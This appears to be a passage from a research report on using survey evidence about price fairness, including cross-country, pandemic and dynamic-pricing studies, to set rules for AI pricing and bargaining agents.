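The sellers in the 1986 vignettes were shopkeepers, landlords and firms run by people, so people's judgments of them might not apply to software. Nofar Duani, Alixandra Barasch and Vicki Morwitz studied prices that vary with a customer's age, gender, race or socioeconomic status. According to USC Marshall's *Research* (2024), an article from Duani's business school, people found such prices fairer when an algorithm set them than when a person did. They felt less judged by an algorithm and thought the company's intentions were less exploitative. The preference for algorithms disappeared when prices varied over time, and reversed when the aim was to give disadvantaged groups a discount. Raising the price of shovels in a snowstorm is a change over time, so people would probably judge a pricing agent that did this much as they judged the hardware store.

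Customers' reactions also depend on the type of algorithm that sets the price. *Let your algorithm shine* (2023), on hospitality and tourism, found that customers who were charged more than others reacted less negatively when they knew an algorithm had set the price, provided it was not too humanlike. An agent that bargains in fluent English may therefore seem too humanlike to benefit. In *Exploring Consumer Perceptions of Fairness in Human-Developed vs. AI-Based Pricing Algorithms* (2025), 600 football fans rated algorithms designed by people as fairer than AI-driven ones, which they found less transparent. *Who Prices the Beef?* (2025) reports that customers forgave an employee for overcharging them more easily than they forgave an AI.

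Delegation can reduce blame even without software. In *Delegating Responsibility to the Market*, a laboratory experiment, people reacted less destructively to the same unfavourable terms when the other side had chosen a competitive auction than when it had dictated the terms. But a firm that delegates its pricing to an agent still decides to use the agent and keeps the proceeds. If customers are lenient because they think an algorithm makes the firm's intentions less exploitative, they are probably mistaken, and developers should instead use people's judgments of a human seller. If customers are lenient because they feel less judged by an algorithm, there is more reason to count their leniency, since feeling less judged is a real benefit to them.

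### How to design a better survey

Asking experts instead of the public would not solve the problem. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) found that high levels of academic expertise did not appear to reduce the effects of wording and question order on judgments about the moral dilemmas they tested. Repeating the survey might not help either. As the Experimental Philosophy Blog points out, a person's intuitions can each be stable and still contradict one another, in which case every new survey would produce the same contradiction.

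Survey designers can instead write each case in several ways and show each version to a separate random group. For the car dealer, they would describe the change as a surcharge, as the end of a discount, and as an old price and a new one. They would also vary the size of the firm and whether a person or an AI sets the price. A verdict passes this test if every version falls on the same side of the threshold. With a threshold of one half, the verdict on the dealer's increase fails, because 71% of respondents called the surcharge unfair and 42% called the end of the discount unfair. With a threshold of one third, both figures would be above it, so the verdict would pass and the increase would be clearly prohibited.

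Testing each wording on a separate group can't show how many individuals would contradict themselves. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong therefore argue in *Moral framing effects within subjects* that researchers must also give the same person more than one version. The dealer's figures are consistent with 29% of people changing their verdict with the wording, but also with 87% doing so, 58% in one direction and 29% in the other.

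The designers should therefore also show other respondents the versions side by side and ask, as Frisch did, whether they deserve the same verdict. If most say yes, the designers can ask what that verdict should be. If most say no, the designers should ask why and state the answer as a fact in the vignette. For example, if people excuse the dealer because they assume the discount was temporary, the next version can say that it lasted two weeks or two years. Stating the duration helps because an agent can look it up, unlike whether "discount" is the right word.

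Side-by-side questions also have weaknesses, because respondents may exaggerate a small difference once they notice it, or repeat their first answer to seem consistent. Putting unrelated questions between the two versions makes such repetition less likely. Because the two methods have different weaknesses, a verdict confirmed by both is much safer to build into an agent than a verdict confirmed by only one.

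It is uncertain how many verdicts would pass both tests. Hannan, Chen and Joseph (2021), in *Who Gets What, According to Whom?*, asked 747 people which of two individuals should receive or lose a service, such as a tuition stipend or a ventilator. Mentioning fairness, or asking whom to take the service from instead of whom to give it to, rarely changed the answers. But participants always compared two individuals, which may have made the wording matter less. The exceptions also came in low-stakes cases, which would include most shop prices. When a case fails either test, the agent should ask a person to decide. Otherwise, its principal could pick whichever description permits the higher price.

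## How far the judgments agree across countries and groups

A firm with umbrella shops in Zurich and Tianjin could use the same pricing agent in both. Whether the agent should follow the same norms depends on what people in the two cities agree about. They may disagree about the general rule, such as whether only higher costs justify a higher price. The two cities may share the rule but differ in how many people condemn a particular price rise. Or people may disagree about the reference transaction. For example, one customer may compare today's price with last week's, and another with what a friend paid.

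Developers would have to respond differently to each kind of disagreement. If only the reference transaction varies, they can keep the dual-entitlement formula and use the local reference price p₀. If the verdicts vary, they need local estimates of how many people would call an action unfair. If the rule varies, the formula is wrong in some countries, even with local data.

### Moscow and New York

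The Soviet Union was a hard test of the rule because the state had set most prices there for decades. For *Popular Attitudes toward Free Markets*, Shiller, Boycko and Korobov (1991) telephoned random samples of people in Moscow and New York in May 1990 and asked them the same questions. Eyster and colleagues give the sample sizes as 391 in Moscow and 361 in New York. For *Popular Attitudes towards Markets and Democracy*, Boycko and Shiller (2016) repeated the questions in the same order in November 2015, with 301 people in Moscow and 300 in greater New York.

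The interviewers said that flower prices usually go up on a holiday, when demand is great, and asked whether it was fair for sellers to raise them. Muscovites would have thought of International Women's Day and New Yorkers of Mother's Day. The interviewers also described a small factory that sells kitchen tables for $1,000, can't meet the demand, and raises the price by $100 although its costs have not changed. They then asked, "Apart from fairness, should the factory have the right to raise the price?" They gave the amounts in local currency, adjusted for inflation.

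| Answer | Moscow 1990 | New York 1990 | Moscow 2015 | New York 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raising flower prices on a holiday is unfair | 66% | 68% | 67% | 55% |
| Raising the price of the tables is unfair | 66% | 70% | 68% | 57% |
| The factory should not have the right to raise it | 43% | 41% | 53% | 35% |
| The government should limit flower prices, even if that might cause a shortage | 54% | 28% | 43% | 22% |

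In 1990, about two-thirds of respondents in both Moscow and New York called both price rises unfair. By 2015, Moscow had a market economy, but Muscovites' answers had hardly changed, while New Yorkers had become more tolerant. Of the 300 New York respondents, 55% still objected to higher holiday flower prices, but the margin of error is nearly 6 points, so they may not reflect a majority of New Yorkers.

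The cities differed more over what to do about an unfair price. In both years, Muscovites were about twice as likely as New Yorkers to want the government to limit flower prices. Many people also thought the factory had the right to make a price increase they considered unfair. In New York in 1990, 70% called the increase unfair but only 41% would have denied the factory the right to make it, so at least 29% thought it was unfair but would not have denied that right. An agent bound by fairness judgments would therefore avoid some price increases that many of the people who consider them unfair would still allow.

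People with the same attitudes can behave differently because their circumstances differ. In *Hunting for Homo Sovieticus*, Shiller, Boycko and Korobov (1992) tried to separate attitudes from circumstances in 2,670 interviews across Russia, Ukraine, the United States, Japan and both parts of Germany. For example, people in ex-communist countries hoarded more goods at home, but anyone who expects shortages has reason to hoard, so this didn't show that they were more acquisitive. To measure attitudes, the interviewers described a hypothetical situation in full, so that everyone was judging the same circumstances. The question about price limits doesn't meet that standard, because the warning of a shortage may have meant little to Muscovites who already queued for most things. The table question comes closer because it rules out higher costs, and the two cities nearly agreed on it in 1990.

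Habibi (1995), in *Popular Attitudes Toward Free Markets in Iran, the Former Soviet Union*, repeated the Moscow and New York survey with a random sample in Tehran in 1994. A larger share of Iranians than of Russians or Americans thought price rises caused by demand were unfair, and Iranians gave the most support to price controls and rationing. Most Muscovites and New Yorkers also thought these price rises were unfair, so the Tehran sample supported the same norm by a larger majority.

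### The 1986 questions in Switzerland and China

Western Europeans also distinguish between price increases that follow higher costs and those that follow higher demand. Eyster and colleagues cite two surveys. Frey and Pommerehne surveyed 1,750 households in Switzerland and Germany, who disliked price increases that raised the seller's markup. In *Perceptions of price fairness* (2008), Gielissen, Dutilh and Graafland surveyed 307 Dutch people, who thought price increases fair when they followed a rise in costs and unfair when they followed a rise in demand.

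Evidence from China is a more serious challenge to the idea that these judgments agree across countries. In *A study of fairness judgments in China, Switzerland and Canada*, Gao (2009) put fourteen of the 1986 questions to 180 Chinese students, 180 other Chinese adults and 202 people in Switzerland, with each person answering seven, and compared the answers with those of the original Canadian respondents. Gao translated the questions into Chinese, had another person translate them back, and replaced lettuce with Chinese cabbage and snow shovels with umbrellas. The table gives the share who called each action unfair.

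| Case | Canada | Switzerland | China, non-students | China, students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grocer passes on a higher wholesale cost | 21% | 12% | 10% | 11% |
| Landlord raises the rent to cover higher costs | 25% | 22% | 22% | 24% |
| Landlord raises the rent because the tenant is unlikely to move | 91% | 92% | 63% | 80% |
| Store raises the price of shovels or umbrellas in a storm | 82% | 71% | 47% | 42% |
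| Store auctions its last doll | 74% | 32% | 36% | 34% |
| Factory passes on half of a cost saving | 21% | 8% | 6% | 4% |
| Factory keeps the whole of a cost saving | 47% | 23% | 30% | 43% |

Nearly everyone accepts that a seller may pass on a higher cost, even when the seller is a landlord and the tenant will have to move out. Opinions diverge over raising prices when demand increases. In Canada, 82% of respondents called such an increase unfair for shovels, while 47% of 90 Chinese respondents called it unfair for umbrellas. The different product doesn't explain the gap, because 49% of 61 Chinese students called the increase unfair when Gao later gave them the original shovel question. The margin of error on the 47% is about 10 points, so Chinese opinion on umbrellas may lean slightly either way, but it is still far from the Canadian figure.

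Gao attributes the difference mainly to culture. On the social psychologist Geert Hofstede's indices, China scores higher than Switzerland or Canada for accepting unequal power and lower for individualism, so Chinese respondents might defer more to sellers. But this doesn't explain the doll auction answers, because the Swiss were as tolerant of the auction as the Chinese. The Canadian answers were also more than twenty years older than the others. Online auctions were familiar by the time Gao ran the surveys, so a Canadian asked in 2008 might have minded the doll auction less too. The Swiss and Chinese surveys were only two years apart, in 2008 and 2006, and the gap between them on storm prices was still 24 points.

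Gao also allows that people may have reported what they think sellers do instead of what sellers should do. If Tianjin's street sellers usually charge more for umbrellas when it rains, the rainy-day price could be the reference transaction, and charging it would take nothing from the customer. In that case, Chinese and Canadian respondents could share the rule and still judge the price increase differently. The survey can't show whether this happened because it had no question about what an umbrella normally costs in the rain.

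Responses to the photocopying shop scenario give some support to the idea that reference transactions vary. In Canada, 83% objected to the current employee's pay cut and only 27% to the replacement's lower wage. Among Chinese non-students, the figures were 67% and 53%. Canadians evidently thought the earlier wage gave the current employee a strong personal claim, much stronger than the Chinese respondents thought it was. Experiments with actual prices suggest that an agent in China has more reason to distinguish a regular customer from a newcomer, whereas these wage judgments would imply that it has less.

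### Whose price the customer compares

Bolton, Keh and Alba (2013), in *Culture and Marketplace Effects on Perceived Price Fairness*, ran experiments with Chinese and American students. They warn against comparing average ratings between countries, since respondents in each may use the scale differently. It is safer to measure how much one detail changes the ratings within each country and then compare those changes.

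In the first experiment, 334 students imagined buying a shirt and then learning that someone else had paid about $10 more or $10 less for the same shirt at the same store and time. They rated the fairness of their own price from 1 to 7. American students rated it about 2 points higher when they had paid less than the other person, whether that person was a close friend or a stranger. Among Chinese students, the difference was also 2 points when the other person was a friend, but only 0.9 when it was a stranger. In the published version, *How do price fairness perceptions differ across culture?*, Bolton and colleagues attribute the Chinese pattern partly to "face", or status within one's social network, which suffers more when a friend got the better deal.

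A second experiment, with 255 students, is more relevant to personalised pricing. The students imagined buying a jacket either as a loyal customer or on their first visit, while a friend with the opposite history paid either 20% more or 20% less. The table shows how much fairer they rated their own price when they paid less than the friend.

| The student imagines being | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
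| A loyal customer, compared with a first-time buyer | 2.8 points | 1.5 points |
| A first-time buyer, compared with a loyal customer | 0.2 points | 1.8 points |

Chinese newcomers hardly minded paying more than a regular, so a discount for loyal customers should cause them little offence. Americans would object to it more. Charging loyal customers extra is risky in both countries, especially in China. A profit-maximising agent could easily do this by accident, since regulars often compare prices less and tolerate a higher price for longer.

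A third experiment suggests that these patterns are not fixed national traits. In it, 188 American students first saw a travel advertisement showing either a person alone on a beach or a family holding hands. Those who saw the family reacted strongly to a friend's price and hardly at all to a stranger's, much as the Chinese students had. The groups were small, with 14 to 34 students each, and experiments in which a brief cue changes later judgments have often failed to replicate. If the result is real, the context in which a shop presents its prices can matter as much as the country.

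The effect of bargaining on fairness judgments may also differ by country. In another experiment, students paid $100 for a jacket and learned that a friend had paid $80 for the same one. American students rated their price 2.9 when told nothing more, and 4.1 when told that both buyers had negotiated, as was customary with this retailer. For Chinese students the ratings were 2.7 and 2.4, a difference too small to mean much in groups of 24. Bolton and colleagues suggest that bargaining is so normal in China that mentioning it told the students nothing new. An auction, by contrast, made the price difference more acceptable in both countries. An agent that haggles therefore could not assume that people everywhere will find unequal prices more acceptable because both buyers negotiated.

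### Keeping the savings when costs fall

The most direct challenge to dual entitlement comes from research on asymmetric pricing, in which a firm raises its price when costs rise but doesn't lower it when they fall. In a meta-analysis, Chen, Bolton and colleagues (2018, *Culture, Relationship Norms, and Dual Entitlement*) found that this practice was less common in collectivist countries, where people define themselves more by their relationships. In their experiments, consumers in those cultures also considered it less fair. A University of Kentucky article on the research contrasts Singapore with the United States, and reports that airlines withdrew fuel surcharges in Japan and the Philippines while many of the higher fares elsewhere remained.

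Chen and colleagues explain the difference by what people expect of a firm. Under exchange norms, each side looks after its own interests, so a firm may keep what it saves, whereas under communal norms a firm should care about its customers, so keeping the whole saving looks selfish. Leading people to think in communal terms changed their judgments as this explanation predicts. According to the Kentucky article, people accept asymmetric pricing more readily from a financial adviser than from a doctor, so the type of business matters as well as the country. In *Dual Entitlement Revisited* (2020), Chen and colleagues found the same cultural difference in managers' pricing decisions.

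Gao's results seem to contradict this, since fewer Chinese non-students than Canadians objected to the factory that kept all of its savings (30% against 47%). But that question described only a fall in costs, whereas asymmetric pricing also includes an earlier rise, as in the rug store case. American students also tended to object to the rug store's pricing, so the cultures probably differ in degree.

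An agent can mostly avoid this disagreement if it reverses cost-based price increases when costs fall, which it must do anyway to stop prices creeping up, and shares any further saving with customers. In Gao's comparison, no more than 21% of any group objected to the factory that passed on half of its saving. The firm gives up some profit that many customers would have let it keep, but it doesn't have to work out what a firm owes its customers in each place.

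### Differences within a country

National averages can hide large differences between groups. In Gao's survey, 80% of Chinese students and 63% of other adults objected to the landlord who exploited his tenant's new job. Fewer students (47%) than non-students (67%) called the photocopying employee's pay cut unfair. Gao points out that rent is a large expense for students, while most of the non-students had jobs. People may object most to what could happen to them, and Gielissen and colleagues also found that self-interest affected Dutch judgments of fair prices. A firm that surveys only students will therefore misjudge what its customers consider fair.

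Some apparent differences between countries may be differences between urban and rural people. Bolton and colleagues asked 489 students how much of a $10 price difference between two stores was fair, given various explanations. American students accepted 78% of the difference when the more expensive store carried stock it might not sell, and Chinese students accepted 48%. But among students from urban backgrounds, answers from the two countries were similar. The researchers suggest that people from rural areas had less experience of competitive markets and the reasons sellers in them charge more. Gender mattered very little. Gao compared men and women on fourteen questions in three samples and found one significant difference, which is no more than chance would produce.

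Education has a larger effect. In Boycko and Shiller's surveys, people with at least some college education were 20 percentage points less likely to say the factory had no right to raise its price. This doesn't isolate the effect of studying economics, which teaches students that a higher price can draw in more supply. *Is the Price Right?* (Elias, Lacetera and Macis, 2022) comes closer to testing the effect of that lesson. Most of its 7,612 Canadian and American respondents disapproved of unregulated price surges, but respondents accepted them more readily when the survey made the economic tradeoffs prominent. Economists and the public may therefore disagree partly about what high prices do, and giving people that information could narrow the disagreement. It remains uncertain how much economics training itself changes people's judgments, because economics students may have been more tolerant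 of high prices before they enrolled.

Political outlook could matter just as much, but Boycko and Shiller did not control for it, and Gao compared students with non-students and men with women, not people with different politics. If 55% of the public call a price unfair, the share may be similar across parties, or it may be 85% among one party's supporters and only 25% among another's. Imposing the majority's verdict is harder to justify in the second case. Asking a language model to answer as a conservative and then as a socialist wouldn't show which case applies unless its answers could be checked against those of real people.

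Citizens and traders may also judge fairness by different standards. *Concepts of price fairness*, a study of the Dutch coffee market, found that citizens thought the price should give coffee farmers at least enough to subsist on, while key players in the trade held different views. The citizens' standard doesn't depend on the reference price, because last year's price may also have been too low for farmers to live on. An agent that buys from poor suppliers therefore can't assume that the public would judge its prices by the same reference-price rule that applies to selling shovels.

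### Where the evidence is thin

Researchers have put the 1986 questions, or similar ones, to people in Canada, the United States, Switzerland, Germany, the Netherlands, Russia, Iran and China. Snir and colleagues found large differences between Americans and Israelis in 2020. None of these countries is in South Asia, sub-Saharan Africa or Latin America. The samples are also often narrow. Some came from large cities (Moscow, New York and Tehran), Bolton and colleagues recruited students at leading universities, and Gao approached people on trains and shopping streets.

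Newer pricing practices have even less coverage. Poort and Zuiderveen Borgesius believed theirs was the first detailed European survey of attitudes to different forms of price discrimination, and said such surveys were rare outside Europe too.

For bargaining agents, the most important gap in the evidence is in markets without fixed prices. Nearly all the vignettes describe a seller who sets a take-it-or-leave-it price. But *When do fair beliefs influence bargaining behavior* points out that even Americans routinely negotiate their largest purchases, such as houses and cars. Suppose a rug seller always asks for $100 and usually settles for $60. When tourists fill the town, the seller's agent still asks for $100 but won't go below $80. The agent has complied with the formula if p₀ is the asking price, which hasn't changed, but has broken it by $20 if p₀ is the usual settlement. To choose between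 the two, developers need to know which one local buyers treat as the normal deal.

### What an agent could take from one country to another

The safest common rule is that sellers may pass on increases in the cost of goods, since no more than a quarter of any group in Gao's comparison objected to either example. A ban on charging customers more because they can't easily leave is nearly as safe. The lowest share objecting to this practice, 63% among Chinese non-students, is far enough above half that sampling error is unlikely to explain the majority. Both rules still need testing in regions that haven't been surveyed, but a firm entering a new country could reasonably start with them.

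An agent's designers should measure how the public judges price rises caused by demand in the places where its customers live, because those customers will judge the price by their own expectations. Suppose an agent may do anything that fewer than half the public call unfair. By Gao's figures, it could charge the storm price in China but not in Canada or Switzerland. With a threshold of one third, it could not charge that price in any of the three. The designers should also ask the local public whether they compare their price with a friend's or a stranger's, whether negotiation excuses unequal prices, and which price counts as normal where people haggle.

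Averaging the countries into one global norm would not avoid this work. For the storm price, the simple average of the shares who called it unfair in Canada, in Switzerland and among Chinese non-students is 67%. Weighting each country by population lowers the figure to about 48%, because China has nearly all the people. Whether a majority finds the price unfair would then depend on the weights, which no respondent had considered.

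A local survey needs only about 1,070 randomly chosen respondents per question for a margin of error of 3 points, compared with 10 points for Gao's groups of 90. Until a firm has such a survey, its agent should hold the usual price when demand rises. This would cost the umbrella shop in Tianjin some profit that about half of local people would have let it take, but an agent that raised prices by default in Toronto would be doing what four-fifths of the original respondents condemned.

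## How the judgments change with time and emergencies

Kahneman and colleagues warned that people accept a reference transaction as the standard because it is normal, not necessarily because it is just. They expected that terms people first call unfair could in time become the reference. This does no harm when the judgments only describe public opinion, but it creates a loop when they are used as a value specification. What firms usually charge shapes what customers expect, and therefore what they call fair, which is supposed to limit what the firms' agents charge.

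Suppose customers' idea of the normal price moves a quarter of the way (an invented fraction) towards each new price they meet. A store that has always sold shovels for $20 begins to charge $32 in every storm. After the first storm, customers think of $23 as normal, and after the fourth, about $28. If the store's agent then surveyed them, it would find that they tolerated prices they would have condemned four storms earlier. If every seller had kept to $20, the normal price would have stayed at $20. Relying on surveys therefore doesn't raise prices by itself, but it allows the agent to charge prices that customers accept only because of past violations, including those by other sellers.

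Customers can get used to a price, such as $28 for a shovel, or to a practice, such as charging more for shovels whenever it snows. Getting used to the practice would matter more, because customers would no longer distinguish between higher costs and higher demand, and dual entitlement depends on that distinction.

### An experiment on adaptation

*What Makes a Price Fair?* (Herz and Taubinsky, 2018) tested in a Zurich laboratory whether past deals change which deals people will accept. In the main experiment, 150 people, mostly students, spent 15 rounds in one of two markets. Proposers offered to divide 100 chips with a responder, who could accept or refuse, and the chips were lost if nobody accepted. Each chip was worth three times as much money to a proposer as to a responder, so an equal division of the money would have given the responder 75 chips. The average offer was 78 chips in the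 market where two proposers competed for each responder, and 31 in the market where two responders competed for each proposer's offer.

After the competition ended, each responder played another 15 rounds with one proposer at a time, stating the smallest offer they would accept before seeing the actual offer. The computer rejected any offer below this minimum, so demanding more could cost responders real money. In the first of these rounds, responders used to generous offers demanded 49 chips on average, and those used to poor offers demanded 36, although both groups were now playing the same game. The gap narrowed by about 0.4 chips a round, so roughly half of it remained at the end.

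It is less clear what had changed in the responders' minds. Herz and Taubinsky use a model in which a responder feels entitled to a share *r* of the total money and dislikes falling short of it with strength β. An offer of *x* chips gives the responder *x* and the proposer 3(100 − *x*), which makes a total of 300 − 2*x*. The responder accepts if *x* is at least β times the shortfall, *r*(300 − 2*x*) − *x*. The smallest acceptable offer is therefore

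x = 300βr / (1 + β + 2βr).

If β is 0.67 for everyone, the results imply that one group felt entitled to 39% of the money and the other to 61%. But the formula produces the same 36 and 49 chips if everyone felt entitled to half and β was 0.46 for one group and 0.94 for the other. On the first account, people who had received poor offers came to think they deserved less. On the second, they still thought they deserved half but minded less when they didn't get it. The data fit both accounts equally well. The difference matters for a norm because only the first account involves a change of mind about fairness, while the second is closer to resignation.

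Two further experiments, with 294 people, separated the effect of what participants had seen from the effect of what they had earned. In one, people switched roles halfway, so some had seen low offers but profited from them. In the other, everyone saw the average offers in both markets. Observation accounted for 50% to 75% of the effect, and people's own earnings for the rest. A shop's prices may therefore change what seems normal to people who have never bought anything there. If most hardware stores raised their prices in storms, customers of the one store that didn't might also object less to higher prices in storms.

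These participants were dividing a fixed sum rather than judging a shop, and each session lasted little more than an hour. The experiment is good evidence that experience can shift what people accept, but it doesn't show how fast this happens among shoppers, or whether it applies to practices as well as prices.

### What people called fair in the pandemic

The shortages of 2020 let researchers ask the old questions during a real emergency. For *Price Gouging in a Pandemic*, Buccafusco, Hemel and Talley (2021) surveyed 656 Americans online in early May 2020. One case described a supermarket that raised the price of hand sanitiser from $3 to $4 a few days after the first local case of Covid-19. Of the 467 people who judged it, 43% called the increase unfair. When the new price was $10, 86% called it unfair.

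The researchers also gave 65 people the snow shovel question with its original wording. Fewer than half objected to the increase from $15 to $20, compared with 82% in Canada in the 1980s. Part of this difference comes from the order of the questions, since some respondents had already judged an increase to $50. Among those who saw the $20 price first, 62% objected, but that group was about half of the 65, so the margin of error is around 17 points. The new respondents also lived outside Canada and answered online instead of by telephone. Opinion may well have softened over 35 years, but this comparison is weak evidence of it.

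Buccafusco and colleagues suggest that online auctions and surge pricing, in which ride-hailing companies charge more at busy times, have accustomed people to prices that follow demand. Their own auction question doesn't fit this well, because fewer than one in five respondents thought it fair for the supermarket to auction its remaining sanitiser. They disliked auctions at least as much as the Canadians who had judged the doll auction a decade before eBay existed. Nearly all of them (97%) accepted a limit of one bottle per customer at the usual price. An agent with forty shovels to sell before a storm could likewise keep its usual price and limit each customer to one.

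That survey never compared price increases caused by higher costs with those caused by higher demand, so it can't show whether people still distinguished between the two. Snir and colleagues came closer by comparing supply shortages with higher demand. Of the 1,043 Israelis in their study, 68% found a price increase unacceptable after a supply shortage and 82% after a rise in demand, a somewhat sharper distinction than the Americans drew. The direction of the difference agrees with dual entitlement in both countries, but most Israelis rejected even increases caused by a shortage, as did most Americans for hand sanitiser (55%) and toilet paper (68%).

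Americans' judgments depended more on the product than on the stated cause. The table shows the percentage who found the price increase unacceptable, for all stated causes combined.

| Product | United States | Israel |
|---|---|---|
| Toilet paper | 68% | not asked |
| Eggs | not asked | 83% |
| Hand sanitiser | 68% | 79% |
| Face masks | 52% | 71% |
| Dijon mustard | 40% | 78% |
| Chicken | 37% | 76% |

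A desire to protect necessities explains only part of the American pattern. Each extra point of importance on a five-point scale made Americans about 3 percentage points more likely to object. They rated toilet paper 2.5 points above mustard, which accounts for 7 or 8 points of the 28-point gap in objections between the two. Buccafusco and colleagues found no difference between hand sanitiser and potato crisps. Developers should therefore be wary of giving an agent more freedom over the prices of luxuries.

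The two surveys also show how easily a researcher could mistake a difference in method for a change in opinion. Both recruited Americans through the same online marketplace and asked about hand sanitiser that had gone up by around a third, yet 43% objected in May and 68% at the end of the year. People may have become angrier as the pandemic went on. But when respondents in May saw the smaller increase before the larger one, between 50% and 67% objected, depending on the product, which nearly closes the gap. A survey that tracks opinion over the years has to keep the same wording, order and way of finding respondents.

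The pandemic also raised a question missing from the 1986 cases: what does a firm owe its customers when its product gets worse? Friedman and Toubia (2022), in *Pricing Fairness in a Pandemic*, described a yoga studio that could no longer teach indoors but kept its usual price. In one version, it moved online, its costs stayed the same, and customers valued each class $5 less. In the other, it moved outdoors, customers were just as happy, and its costs fell by $5 per customer. On a scale from 1 (completely unfair) to 9 (completely fair), 344 people gave the price an average of 5.95 when the class had lost value and 6.57 when the studio had saved money. The dual-entitlement formula treats the two cases alike because it has no term for quality. An agent should therefore take p₀ from a product of the same quality. Otherwise, it could keep the price while quietly selling something worse.

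Friedman and Toubia also tested which costs justify a higher price. A hotel that raised its rates by 5% to pay for extra cleaning scored 7.20. One that raised them by 5% to make up for rooms left empty for social distancing scored 6.15, and describing this as a higher cost per guest raised the score only to 6.33. The hotel result fits the older finding that a cost must belong to the transaction in question to justify a higher price. This matters for software because an agent that divides total costs by the number of guests will count empty rooms as a higher cost per guest, as most accounting systems would. The kind of cost made no difference for airlines, which scored between 5.69 and 5.93. Friedman and Toubia had not predicted this, though they note that airlines tend to have worse reputations than hotels.

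### Practices that became familiar

Airlines were the first to vary prices systematically with demand, and hotels copied them. *Perceived Fairness of Yield Management* (Kimes, 1994) reports a late-1992 survey of 118 guests at a hotel in Ithaca, New York. About half the questionnaires were about airlines and half about hotels. In one case, a firm openly advertised that it charged 10% more to people who booked within three days of departure. On a scale from 1 (highly acceptable) to 7 (highly unacceptable), guests rated the practice 3.0 for an airline and 4.29 for a hotel. When the firm kept the policy quiet, the average was 5.72, and airlines were rated no better than hotels. Familiarity seems to have helped airlines only when they were open about the policy.

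Researchers repeated a shorter version of the survey in 2001 with 65 guests at Cornell University's hotel. *Percepções sobre a Justiça do Yield Management* (Fernandes, Sancovschi and Gomes, 2017) reports that the difference between airlines and hotels was no longer significant, which the 2001 researchers attributed to the spread of variable rates among hotels. With so few respondents, the 2001 survey could easily have missed a gap as large as the one in 1992. Fernandes and colleagues asked Brazilian students similar questions and found them more accepting than either American group, but that could be due to the country rather than the passage of time.

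Even those who believe that acceptance grew don't say that people came to approve of these practices. Kimes thought that airline customers might see them as usual without seeing them as fair. Hospitality Technology's *Can direct hotel room pricing policy explanations strengthen guest loyalty?* draws the same distinction. It dates most of the growth in frequent travellers' acceptance to the 1990s, and describes a study in which familiarity was the largest factor in whether people judged a hotel's pricing fair.

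Decades of exposure to variable air fares have not led a majority of people to call them fair. YouGov's *Do travellers like dynamic pricing?* asked people in 17 markets in April 2024 whether it was fair for prices to vary with factors such as demand, time of day or season. For flights, 39% said it was fair and 47% unfair. Respondents were slightly more favourable about hotels (42% and 46%) and trains (41% and 44%), although airlines had used the practice longest. Americans are no fonder of dynamic pricing in general. In Ipsos' *People are not fans of dynamic pricing*, six in ten call it "gouging" and three in ten call it fair. Both surveys capture a single point in time, so the share who say "fair" may have risen from a lower level.

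People's judgments seem to depend on their reasons as well as their habits. *By Fair Means or Foul?* reports on focus groups that the consumer organisation Which? held with 31 people in Britain. Participants were more willing to accept changing prices for flights and ride-hailing than for concert tickets. They knew about the ticket prices from extensive news coverage but still thought them greedy. They accepted higher ride prices partly because these bring out more drivers at busy times.

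Younger people are more tolerant of dynamic pricing. Retail Technology Innovation Hub's *Dynamic pricing not coming to consumer goods anytime soon* describes a British poll by a retail technology company in which 41% of people aged 18 to 34 expressed some support for it, compared with 6% of those over 55. The Harris Poll's *Dynamic Pricing Frustrating Consumers* reports a smaller difference in the United States, where 15% of Generation Z and 26% of baby boomers would refuse to spend money at a business that used it. If younger people keep their views as they age, acceptance will rise as they replace older generations, but it may not rise if people become less tolerant with age. Finding out would require asking the same generation again in twenty years.

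The best long comparison is still the surveys in Moscow and New York. Over 25 years, opinion changed in New York, though Moscow's economy had changed more. Wider use of a practice does not guarantee that resistance to it will fade. *Dynamic Discounting* (Zhang, 2025) describes dynamic pricing as spreading to groceries, fast food and World Cup tickets. The following year, American state legislatures considered more than 40 bills on dynamic and surveillance pricing, according to *Explaining Surveillance Pricing and Other Data-Driven Pricing Practices* (Geoghegan, McBrien and colleagues, 2026).

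### How often to update the specification

An agent needs no new survey to keep up with ordinary inflation, because the formula already lets it pass on higher costs. It does need surveys to detect changes in public opinion about a practice, and those changes seem to be slow. The share of New Yorkers who objected to higher flower prices on holidays fell by 13 points in 25 years. The fall from 82% to 62% for snow shovels, if real, took about 35 years. Both declines average roughly half a point a year.

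Two surveys of 1,070 people each can reliably detect a change of about 4 points, which would take eight years at half a point a year. Annual surveys would therefore mostly record noise, and an agent that adopted every new figure might change its conduct just because noise had pushed a verdict across the threshold. How often to survey depends on how close a verdict is to the threshold. At the same pace, the 91% who condemned the landlord for exploiting his tenant's new job would take about eighty years to fall to half. A verdict at 55% could cross the threshold in ten years, so a survey every four or five years would be reasonable. New practices need an earlier check, since nobody knows how quickly opinion about them moves. According to *The Moderating Role of Familiarity in Fairness Perceptions of Revenue Management Pricing* (2007), familiarity with a practice also alters how much the wording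 of prices affects people's judgments, so designers should keep testing several wordings even after one has proved reliable.

An emergency is a bad time to loosen an agent's pricing rules, because the firm then has the most to gain from a favourable reading of public opinion, and a hurried survey will probably be small. Developers should decide beforehand what the agent may do in a shortage, then study people's reactions afterwards. They can still tighten the rules during an emergency, since making an agent more careful for a few weeks does little harm.

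It is harder to decide whether the agent should follow a real change in opinion. A specification that never changed would hold hotels to the expectations of guests who had never heard of an off-season rate. It would also ignore what people learn. If customers accept higher ride prices because these attract drivers, developers can check whether that reason applies elsewhere. It doesn't apply to the hardware store, which can't get another shovel before Thursday at any price.

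An AI agent has less reason to follow a judgment that changed only because people got used to a practice. If customers stop complaining about higher prices during storms only because firms kept charging them, their silence can hardly justify the practice. Firms might even cause such a change on purpose. Survey designers can look for this adaptation by asking separately whether a practice is usual and whether it is fair, and by comparing places where it is common with places where it is rare. If people call it fair only where it is common, adaptation is the more likely explanation, although firms may also have introduced the practice where people minded it least.

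The agent can resist this kind of drift if a price becomes part of its reference only when the rule allowed that price in the first place. If a courier's fee raised the price of a shovel to $23, that price would count, but a rival's storm price of $32 would not, however many winters the rival had charged it. Developers could still relax the rule itself, but only after two successive surveys had supported the change, including in places where the practice was rare. While the rule stays in place, the store in the opening example gives up $480 in every storm, even if customers no longer object to the higher price.

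## Whether people act on these judgments, and what following them costs

Survey respondents can call a price unfair without giving anything up. Someone who tells a telephone interviewer that $32 is an unfair price for a shovel may still buy one at that price and keep shopping at the same store. If most people behave this way, the ratings may reflect little more than a general dislike of paying more. A firm that gives up profit in every storm to respect those ratings would then gain very little goodwill.

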